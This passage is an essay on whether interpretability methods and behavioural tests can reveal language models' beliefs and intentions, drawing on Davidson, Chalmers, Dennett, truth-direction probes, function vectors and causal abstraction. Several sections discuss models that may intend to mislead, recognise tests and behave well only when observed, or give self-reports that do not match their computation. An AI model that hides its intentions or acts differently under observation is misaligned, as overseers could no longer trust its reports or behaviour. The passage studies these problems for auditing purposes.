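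Much existing research finds only concepts inside a network, which is not enough to identify beliefs or intentions. Components for *kill* and *humans* could be active whether the system represents the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to. Even finding a whole proposition doesn't establish the system's attitude toward it. For example, a system that represents a certain group being refused loans may believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

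Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which persist even when inactive. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. No log could list every dispositional attitude, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the occurrent attitudes, or the most significant ones.

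Chalmers avoids a dispute about whether networks have minds by allowing for generalised attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. A thermostat can represent the room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. Davidson would have had little reason to object to a strict definition of that goal, since nobody holds thermostats to standards of rationality. But Chalmers expects more of AI systems. He thinks a system with beliefs and desires must, at least roughly, act in ways that would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true, because this is plausibly part of what having them means. This constitutive principle is much like Davidson's.

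### Solving for beliefs from the inside

Chalmers takes his model from a problem that David Lewis set in 1974. An interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl and has to "solve for the rest", which includes his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. In Chalmers's account, Davidson set the same problem but gave the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Chalmers prefers Lewis's version because it treats internal mechanisms as evidence. For a network, he replaces the physical facts with computational ones. Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his task on a real person, but researchers can come close with a network.

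The makers of Davidson's artificial man also had all the physical facts, but Davidson doubted that those facts could determine what anyone believes without interpretation. To show that they can, Chalmers needs a rule for deriving attitudes from computational facts. Philosophers call such a rule a psychosemantic theory, and Chalmers concedes that nobody has a complete one.

Most partial theories combine two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, such as those of training. If a unit typically fires when the input shows a cat, that is evidence that it represents cats. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. If amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats, that is also evidence that it represents cats. The information principle works well for perception but poorly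 for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often allows several interpretations of the same state.

A small language model that plays the board game Othello satisfies both principles unusually well. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, which shows that the activations carry information about the board. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a white piece in place of a black one, the model made moves that suited the altered board.

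This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board, but most cases are harder to test. The researchers could check every reading against the real position, whereas nobody has an independent record of what a chatbot intends. They also had to decide in advance which propositions to look for, and a thought log would have to include ones that nobody anticipated. Natural language autoencoders, networks trained to turn activations into words and back, are attractive partly because they might find such propositions.

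### Four conditions for a belief

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without identifying what the model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition applies to the internal state, not to the model's report about it. The beliefs that researchers decode should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein connect this condition with Davidson's principle of charity. Researchers who look for beliefs inside a network therefore also start by assuming that the model is largely right about the world, and they use that assumption to choose training examples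 for their probes.

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent. If the method shows that the model believes Paris is in France, it should also show that the model disbelieves that Paris is not in France. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the decoded belief, and the method should also work for compound sentences. Uniformity requires the same method to work across subjects, so one that works for the sizes of numbers should also work for the locations of cities. Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief when it computes its output.

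One popular editing method shows how a state can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Kevin Meng and colleagues located activations in the model GPT-J that were important for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then altered the weights so that the model answered "Rome". Chalmers reports that the edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply the Eiffel Tower, although a person who had acquired the belief would make that connection. Results like this lend some support to the view in Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that such internal methods are too fragile.

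### What happened to the truth direction

The best-studied candidate for a belief is a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell the two apart and achieved high accuracy on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent (guessing would score about 50 percent). Some training on other negated sentences did not restore accuracy.

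Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found part of an explanation, which was that the direction of truth differs between affirmative and negated statements even when both are about cities. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler then showed that two directions together account for the pattern. Their model of the activation a that a statement produces is approximately

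a = m + τg + τps

Here m is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction, and s is a second direction whose relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated.

For affirmative statements, then, truth shifts the activation along g + s, and for negated ones along g − s. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements will look along g + s. How well it does on negated ones depends on how far the two directions agree:

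(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the sum of a general truth direction, g, and a second direction, s, whose sign flips when a statement is negated. On negated statements, this probe can do no better than guess if g and s are equally long, and it tends to call true statements false if s is longer. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can isolate g. Bürger and colleagues found the two directions in several families of models, and their classifier distinguished true statements from false ones about 94 percent of the time.

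This result is progress on coherence and weakens the case against uniformity, but it leaves open what the direction represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries it, from its content, what it is about. Here the vehicle might be g while the content is something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can train probes only on settled facts, which are also widely accepted and easy to verify online. "Most people accept this" reverses under negation just as "this is true" does, so the two-direction result doesn't show which of them the direction represents. Testing the probe on common misconceptions could show this, but only if researchers already had good reason to think that the model represented them as false.

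There is less evidence that models use these representations. Marks and Tegmark asked a model to label statements as true or false and shifted its activations along their candidate truth direction, which changed the probabilities it gave to the two labels. A belief should also affect behaviour outside a labelling task. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a harder test, in which researchers push the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and check whether it stops recommending an umbrella on a rainy day. Even then, a belief's effects depend on the model's goals. Knowing the truth helps a model whose goal is to inform its user and also one whose goal is to deceive, but the two will say opposite things. So researchers have to work out beliefs and goals together, as Davidson claimed, even when they can see every activation.

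### Candidates for intentions

A belief is mistaken if it doesn't match the world, while an intention that doesn't match the world leaves the person with something still to do. The philosopher Iwan Williams examines two candidates for intentions in language models, in a paper he explains on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *#26 Iwan Williams*.

One is the function vector, a compact vector for a task demonstrated in the prompt. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down", following the pattern of opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Eric Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads pass along a vector for the demonstrated task. When they added the vector for opposites while a model processed the word "common" without any examples, the model produced "rare".

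The other candidate comes from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. *What's the plan?* (2026) distinguishes these two signs of planning, the early appearance of the target and the choice of intermediate words that help to reach it, and looks for both in rhyming and question answering.

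Williams compares the candidates with five features that philosophers associate with intentions. Intentions direct behaviour, can concern the near or distant future, can be specific or abstract, play a role in further planning, and involve commitment. Function vectors and planned words both direct behaviour, in that activating them produces the corresponding output. Some philosophers also require that the state exist because it has that effect, as hearts exist because they pump blood. A model trained only to predict existing text has never been selected for producing text, so the states that direct its behaviour may be by-products. Later training on the model's own replies could change that.

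The rhyme example fits the planning side of intention well, since "rabbit" constrains the words that lead up to it. It fits commitment least well. A person who intends to have lunch with a friend has ruled out leaving town that day, and will not reopen the question without a reason. At the end of the carrot line, features for other possible rhymes, such as "habit", were active alongside "rabbit", and all of them seemed to influence what followed. The model then sampled its words from a probability distribution, so another run might have ended differently. Williams concludes that these states bias the outcome without settling it. The text itself could help settle it, since few rhymes still fit once the model has written "starving". But the commitment would then lie partly in the words on the page, and a reading of the activations at the end of the first line would not find it.

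Another problem with function vectors is that they can change with the format of the question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that they were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they had almost no direction in common. They also found what they call concept vectors, which are more stable across formats. A log of intentions would need a state that both drives the behaviour and stays the same from case to case, but the function vectors, which most clearly drive the behaviour, do not stay the same.

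### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb, in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer their method as a first step towards Chalmers's programme. They treat each neuron as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others. They record the neuron's activation in each of a finite set of situations, such as labelled pictures of digits, and call the resulting list of numbers the neuron's reasons vector. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true.

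Suppose that someone begins with probability bₖ for situation k, and that the neuron's activation there is rₖ. After taking the neuron into account, the probability of a proposition A becomes

b′(A) = Σ (k in A) bₖ exp(rₖ) / Σ (all k) bₖ exp(rₖ)

The strength with which the neuron supports A is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds of A:

strength = ½ ln [ (b′(A) / b′(not A)) / (b(A) / b(not A)) ]

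For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2 for a picture of a thick 3, 1 for a thin 3, 0 for a thick 7 and −1 for a thin 7, with all four pictures equally likely at first. Each picture is then weighted by the exponential of its activation, which gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. The two 3s make up 10.11 of the total of 11.48, so the probability that the picture shows a 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the odds rise from 1 to 7.39. The neuron supports "the picture shows a 3" with a strength of half the natural logarithm of 7.39, which is 1. By the same calculation, it supports "the strokes are thick" with strength 0.5. The method can therefore describe neurons that serve several functions at once.

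Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy. In one experiment they took pictures the network normally classified correctly, found the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against the right digit, and reversed and amplified their activations. The network then gave a different answer every time, for every digit except 1. Making it give a particular wrong answer was harder. Changing the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the target digit worked about 60 percent of the time for most digits, and less consistently for 3, 4 and 9.

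The definition depends only on the information a neuron carries, so even a neuron that the rest of the network ignored would have a reasons vector. Evidence that the network uses the neuron has to come from the interventions. The strengths also depend on an arbitrary scale. In many common networks, doubling a neuron's activations and halving its outgoing weights would change its strengths but not the network's output. And a neuron that supports "this is a 3" is at most a reason for a belief about the picture, whereas an auditor usually wants to know the network's reasons for doing something.

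### Intervening before or after translation

Causal abstraction is a more general way to test whether a network implements a simpler process that people can understand. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It needs a network N, a simpler model H, and a map t that translates each state of the network into a state of the simpler model. It also needs to pair each permitted intervention i on the network with an intervention j on the simpler model. H is a causal abstraction of N under this map if, for every starting state x and every permitted intervention,

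t(Nᵢ(x)) = Hⱼ(t(x))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates first, then makes the matching intervention on the simpler model and runs that. Both procedures must give the same result.

Researchers test this with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose that a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds z. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 7, then runs it again on 1 + 2 + 3 with that group's activations copied from the second run. If the group stores x + y, it now holds 9, and the network should output 12. If it stores y + z instead, the output should be 13, and if it stores only x, the output should be 9. The hypothesis is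 scored by the proportion of such swaps for which it correctly predicts the network's output. If a variable is spread over many neurons, researchers can search for a set of directions in activation space that carries it.

This makes Lewis's causal roles testable by experiment, because a simple causal model with variables for a belief, a desire and an action describes such roles. If swapping the network's candidate states between runs changed its actions as the causal model predicted, those states would occupy the roles. A swap can also distinguish a state that merely correlates with a belief from one that plays a belief's causal role. The test is only as good as the causal model, though. Davidson's climber, whose desire to be rid of the other man made his hands slip, shows how hard it is to write one that captures acting for a reason.

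### When too many maps fit

The most serious technical objection is that causal abstraction may be too easy to satisfy. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained networks to compute simple logical functions, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they worked. They found that several different circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, several incompatible algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit it in different places.

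*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, goes further and proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be as complicated as one likes. Different inputs generally produce different activations, even in an untrained network, so a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm itself. The researchers demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random, which could not correctly complete sentences like "After Ann and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to". With a sufficiently flexible map, these models still scored 100 percent on interchange interventions for an algorithm that completes such sentences correctly.

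Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, because we can always pair its successive states with the automaton's. Chalmers answered in 1996 that the pairing must also hold in circumstances that did not occur, and that separate parts of the automaton's state must correspond to separate parts of the object. Interchange interventions test what would have happened in other circumstances, but Sutter and colleagues show that this is not enough. Chalmers's demand for separate parts is more useful here, because it restricts which mappings are allowed.

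An unrestricted map may also match every known case without helping to predict the next one, the same weakness as the exhaustive list of activation patterns that Davidson's argument had to allow for. Researchers can address this by restricting the map so that it can fail. Many allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as directions. They can fit the map on one set of inputs and test it on others. They can also fit the same kind of map to a random network, or to scrambled labels as Eftekharizadeh did, and count only the improvement over that baseline.

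None of these limits follows from the definition of causal abstraction. Linearity is an assumption about how networks store information, and if it is wrong for some belief, a linear map will miss that belief. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They hold that a network contains a single explanation of its own behaviour, and that a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the activations at every layer. This rules out explanations that match only the outputs. But two researchers could agree on every activation and still disagree about which activations are beliefs.

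Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that supports prediction and control may be good enough. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but less satisfactory if one acceptable map attributes an intention to mislead and another attributes an honest mistake. Researchers would then need a new intervention for which the two maps predict different results. If they could not find one, they could not tell from the activations which attribution was right.

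### A law for one model

If this programme succeeded, it would produce a hedged law about a particular model. For a specified map and range of inputs, the law would be that whenever the map assigns a belief to the model, the model will, other things being equal, answer, reason and act as a system with that belief would. The evidence for the law would be that a map fitted to some topics also worked for others. This would meet both Goodman's standard for a lawlike statement and Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. Researchers would have to test the law again for each new version of the model, because its weights would be different.

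Work on the truth direction suggests that such laws can be improved. Davidson doubted that anyone could keep making a link between the mental and the physical more precise without moving to a different vocabulary. Bürger and colleagues made one more precise by adding a single condition, whether the sentence contains a negation, which is part of describing the sentence's meaning rather than the network. Their result shows that a failed generalisation about a model's beliefs can lead to a better one, whereas a mere rule of thumb would only have gained another exception. It does not show that such improvements could continue without limit, as a strict law would require.

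The prospects are better for beliefs about plain facts than for intentions. Researchers have a candidate for the state that represents whether a model takes a factual statement to be true, some evidence that the model uses this state, and a partial account of when the state misleads researchers. For intentions, they have found states that can start a task or favour a rhyme, but none that clearly commits the model to one plan and excludes the others. An intention to mislead is even harder to identify, because researchers have nothing like the Othello board to check their reading against.

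## The case that reasons are attributed from behaviour

Interpretationism lets us attribute intentions to a model without first finding them inside the network. It holds that a system has certain beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain and predict its behaviour well by assuming that it has them and is rational. On this view, a woman believes that it will rain if that belief best explains why she takes an umbrella, brings in the washing and says yes when asked if it will rain, and her neurons matter only because they produce this behaviour.

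Reasons can be attributed from behaviour in the same way. The models in Eftekharizadeh's experiments rarely mentioned the expert whose advice had swayed them. If they also followed other experts but ignored the same advice from someone incompetent, deference to experts would predict their choices far better than the reasons they gave, and an auditor could reject those reasons without examining the models' activations.

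Interpretationism is less useful for reports about calculation, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the one, because different methods can produce the same answer.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to its current state. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will work as designed, as when one expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour set. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which he counted some computers as intentional systems on this basis but left open whether they really had beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a stronger claim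 he had made by 1981, that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates the stances with John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. This rule is a strict law with no exceptions. Some groups of cells move across the grid, and in principle one could build a general-purpose computer from such groups and have it play chess against itself.

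Someone who knew only the rule could predict the next move by calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks, but someone who recognised a chess player could predict it by working out White's best move in her head. Her prediction would be riskier, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. "It will make the best move" is therefore a generalisation that allows for exceptions, even though everything in this world follows a strict law.

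### Patterns without matching parts

Dennett's answer to whether the chess player really wants to win depends on what makes a pattern real. He printed a rectangle of 900 dots in which each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, forming five black bars, and then added random errors. Transmitting the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, an efficient code can describe the bars and list the exceptions in roughly 730 bits. If half are wrong, this description is no shorter than the full listing, and the pattern is gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone has found it. Beliefs meet this standard because attributing a few of them predicts a great deal of behaviour, with some errors. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, remarking that nobody has ever got rich by betting on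 the patterns astrologers see.

Fodor thought that the pattern had to come from matching structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett replied with a second set of pictures. He scattered black dots more densely around five centres, then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars appeared, although no step specified an edge. Similarly, many small mechanisms might produce behaviour that fits a belief without any of them being that belief.

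The model trained on Othello moves may be a real example. According to Millière and Buckner, later work suggests that it keeps track of the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one consistent algorithm. Saying that it knows where the pieces are is still a much shorter way to predict its moves than listing those rules.

On this view, attributing a reason to a model can be correct and useful even if no type of internal state corresponds to that reason, so failing to find one inside the network does not refute the attribution. Behaviour that the attribution fails to predict does count against it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues from the intentional stance that an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for a belief but is not necessary.

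Kim's worry that mental properties cause nothing might seem more pressing if no component corresponds to a belief. Dennett responds with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing its lettering. He argues that finding a pattern like this means finding a causal power, because researchers can vary the meaning and observe the difference.

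### How Dennett differs from Davidson

Davidson and Dennett both accepted Quine's view that more than one interpretation can fit everything a person does. Davidson thought this was harmless. He compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought that rival interpretations could give different predictions of what the person would do next.

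Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella. Their interpretations agree on most things and have equally good records, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Brown was right about something important. But Jones may have been right about other things that Brown got wrong, and can put this failure down to noise, as Brown did with his own. The two interpretations may not combine into a better one. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact settles which beliefs were really Ella's. He thought Davidson, whose position is more realist, had overlooked this possibility.

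An auditor choosing between two interpretations of a model is in a better position than Brown or Jones. Dennett concedes that details from just before Ella's act would favour Brown, although anyone who used them would have left the intentional stance. An auditor can examine such details in a network and run the model on the crucial case repeatedly. The auditor may then be able to predict what the model will do without knowing what it really intends.

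### Libraries, librarians and invented names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to a dispute about whether models only pass on what people have written. They use the term "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, and they defend this view for most of what models produce. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the original does, and even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the model's training text.

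Invented names are harder to explain by inherited reference. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and give true facts about the person. It described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description is recognisably of Robespierre, but presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight, so the name could not have inherited its reference. The hypothesis that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre explains the text and predicts the model's answers to further questions about Starlight.

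Lederman and Mahowald count an attribution that fits behaviour as a good explanation only if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts well across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A customer's desire for coffee is a good explanation of what she does, because an account of her cells would be vastly more complicated and add little. Attributing to an apple a desire to reach the ground doesn't meet the standard, because gravitation is just as simple and predicts more.

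They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have intentions. They did not measure how reliably models perform the task, and they acknowledge that a reader's understanding might supply the reference instead. A few striking transcripts also provide little evidence of how well attributing intentions to a model would predict its behaviour elsewhere.

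### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested such predictions directly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three subjects: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who was the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and how a social science experiment would turn out. They asked the models sixteen questions about each case. Some questions were about how likely something was. Others called for a decision, and many of these specified a bet or how bad different mistakes would be.

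They then asked whether a single number z, the model's degree of belief, could account for all its answers. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

ln [P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β ln [z / (1 − z)]

Here α and β describe how the model responds to that particular question. β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour, much as one can find any algorithm in any network using an unrestricted map.

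For the strongest models, a belief inferred from one group of answers predicted the others well, scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The predictions also stayed accurate when tested on a subject or a way of framing the decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Weaker models did worse on both tests, and they often decided differently when an equivalent choice was presented as a bet. By the interpretationist standard, then, having a belief is a matter of degree, and the most capable models meet that standard best.

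The study also found that, for the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. Such a model's stated confidence is therefore good evidence of how it will decide in short problems of this kind. The result does not show that the model can report its reasons equally well.

These beliefs also depend partly on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times and state a probability each time. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from the reasoning the model had just written. An auditor who establishes what a model believes in one conversation therefore can't fully predict what it will believe in the next.

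### Belief or mere acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle what a model believes. One reason is that the results depend on the concepts researchers bring. Labelling the Othello game by black and white, for example, gives very different results from labelling it by "my turn" and "your turn". An internal state can also be ambiguous until someone sees how it functions in a wider setting. Williams took the activity of rival rhymes as a sign that Haiku had not committed to "rabbit". Friedman and Duede point out that people committed to a plan often keep a fallback in mind and carry out the plan in ways that leave the fallback open.

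Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. Acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman, means treating a proposition as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may plan a defence on the assumption that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance varies with the context and the stakes.

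Suppose a coding agent treats last night's backup as complete and deletes some duplicate files. A tester could then raise the stakes by asking it to delete the only other copy of the company's records. If the agent had merely accepted that the backup was complete, it might stop treating this as true despite learning nothing new. If it believed it, it should keep believing it until it saw contrary evidence, such as a log showing that the backup had failed. A probe trained on true and false sentences could respond to both states, because either could guide the agent's actions, recur across subjects and be reasonably consistent with its other states.

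Refusing to delete the records would not be enough to show mere acceptance. An agent that was 95 percent sure of the backup might also refuse, because a 5 percent chance of losing everything is too high. The tester has to distinguish a change in how likely the agent thinks something is from a change in how certain it needs to be before acting. Smolin and Wilder's method can do this when the relative harm of each error is explicit. If missing a case of kidney disease is r times as bad as an unnecessary test, the model should recommend testing whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(r + 1). At a probability of 8 percent, it should recommend the test when r is 19 (a threshold of 5 percent) but not when r is 9 (a threshold of 10 percent). The strongest model's thresholds came closest to the correct ones, as one would expect if its beliefs stayed the same while the stakes changed, though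 the stakes were only hypothetical figures in a prompt.

Friedman and Duede propose what they call ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis, rather than relying on probing alone. They treat conversation as a model's environment and suggest varying the model's training, standing instructions, prompts, available tools and the text it has accumulated. They say the tests should be severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. In one experiment they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics and recorded what the models then chose to do. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about the issue.

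The order in which researchers study behaviour and mechanism can matter, as work on electric fish shows. Biologists had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body. Only after watching the fish hunt did they realise that such signals resemble communication, while prey produce much more localised ones. When they applied localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

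This is a good argument for studying behaviour first, but it does not show that internal methods must fail. Once behavioural tests have separated belief from acceptance in some cases, researchers could use those cases to train a probe and test it on others. Friedman and Duede allow a role for internal tools. They also largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states, so they use the same kind of evidence as the interpretationists but may not accept their theory. They accept that a finding in one context may not hold in another, so their method produces hedged laws with a limited range.

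### Self-reports as data

Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, describes heterophenomenology, a way to use people's reports about their own minds without assuming that the reports are true. The name means the phenomenology of another person rather than oneself. The researcher interprets what people say, catalogues what they believe about their experience, and stays neutral about whether they are right. Dennett imagines that someone bursts into his laboratory to warn him of a fire, and he writes down that the subject believes the building is on fire and asks what that is like.

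Researchers then use other tests to decide how much of the catalogue is true. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, most say they rotate a mental image of one of them. Shepard and Metzler found that the time people took rose steadily with the angle between the two views, by about one second for every 60 degrees in practised subjects. This supported the reports, although other psychologists proposed different explanations for the timings.

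In other experiments, people deny having seen a word that was flashed just before a blank rectangle. But those shown "cold" are more likely to complete "fri" as "frigid", and those shown "scared" are more likely to write "fright". They may have seen the word and forgotten it at once, or taken it in unconsciously. Dennett argues that they cannot tell which, and that we would need a well-supported theory to find out.

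Chalmers preferred to trust such reports unless there was a specific reason for doubt. Dennett challenged him to name an experiment that this policy would permit and heterophenomenology would not. Chalmers agreed that both permitted the same experiments, but said they differed in how researchers interpret the results. With language models there are already specific reasons for doubt, so neutrality is the safer starting point. An auditor would record that Haiku reported carrying the one, try to explain why it gave that report, and use the trace of the computation to check whether the report was true, as researchers used timings to check reports of mental rotation.

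Dennett moves from people's words to the beliefs those words express, and gives people complete authority over how things seem to them. This step in his method is harder to apply to models because it assumes a speaker who means what they say. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Until a model's wider behaviour fits what it has said about itself, the auditor's only data are the model's words and the circumstances in which it produced them.

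### Behaviour that nobody has tested

The main objection to interpretationism is that two systems can behave identically in every observed case and differently in the next one. Millière and Buckner note that models can succeed on a test by exploiting superficial regularities, then fail when the question changes trivially. A model may also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural analysis has to allow for this.

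Interpretationists can reply that observed behaviour is only evidence. *AI Wellbeing* explains that attitudes depend on how a system is disposed to act, including in situations nobody has tried. If two models would act differently when unobserved, they have different dispositions and so may have different attitudes, even if no test has separated them. Behaving well only under observation is also a pattern. An aim of passing tests would predict both the good behaviour and the bad, whereas an aim of being honest would predict only the good.

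This reply does not help with a machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses by looking up its replies in a table of every possible exchange. Its verbal dispositions could match a person's in every case. An interpretationist has to either accept that the table has beliefs or admit that some facts about the machine's insides matter. Davidson admitted the latter in his example of an artificial man with a radio receiver inside. Language models are not literally such tables, since they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

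The reply is more convincing for actual models, but the auditor must still estimate a model's dispositions from a sample of behaviour that the model may have recognised as a test. Internal methods can help. If researchers found activations that distinguished tests from ordinary use, they could suppress those activations and see whether the model behaved differently. An interpretationist could accept the result as evidence about the model's intentions, because it would reveal behaviour that ordinary testing had missed.

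## The case that self-reports are learned ways of speaking

A language model learns to talk about itself from text that people wrote or selected. Those people could not see its activations, so they could not match the words to the states they name. On the most deflationary of the four positions, we should therefore expect the gap between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it says it adds. Training gives a model a vocabulary of belief, feeling and intention, and the model uses these words where they would appear in similar text, whether or not they match its internal states. On this view, the model may still have beliefs and intentions, but its statements about them are poor evidence because it might well say the same things without them.

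### People who tell more than they know

Psychologists have made a similar case about people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. Such cues doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they said they had named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

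Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause that sort of response, often using a theory from their culture, rather than by remembering the process. If so, an outsider with the same theory should give the same answers. To test this, researchers had women read a job application for a post at a crisis centre and rate the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each detail had influenced each rating, while observers who had never seen the application guessed how much such details would influence their own ratings.

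The observers' guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). On intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, the readers' reports were accurate. They correlated at 0.94 with the details' actual effects, but the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. On liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' reports had almost no relation to the actual effects, or a negative one. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

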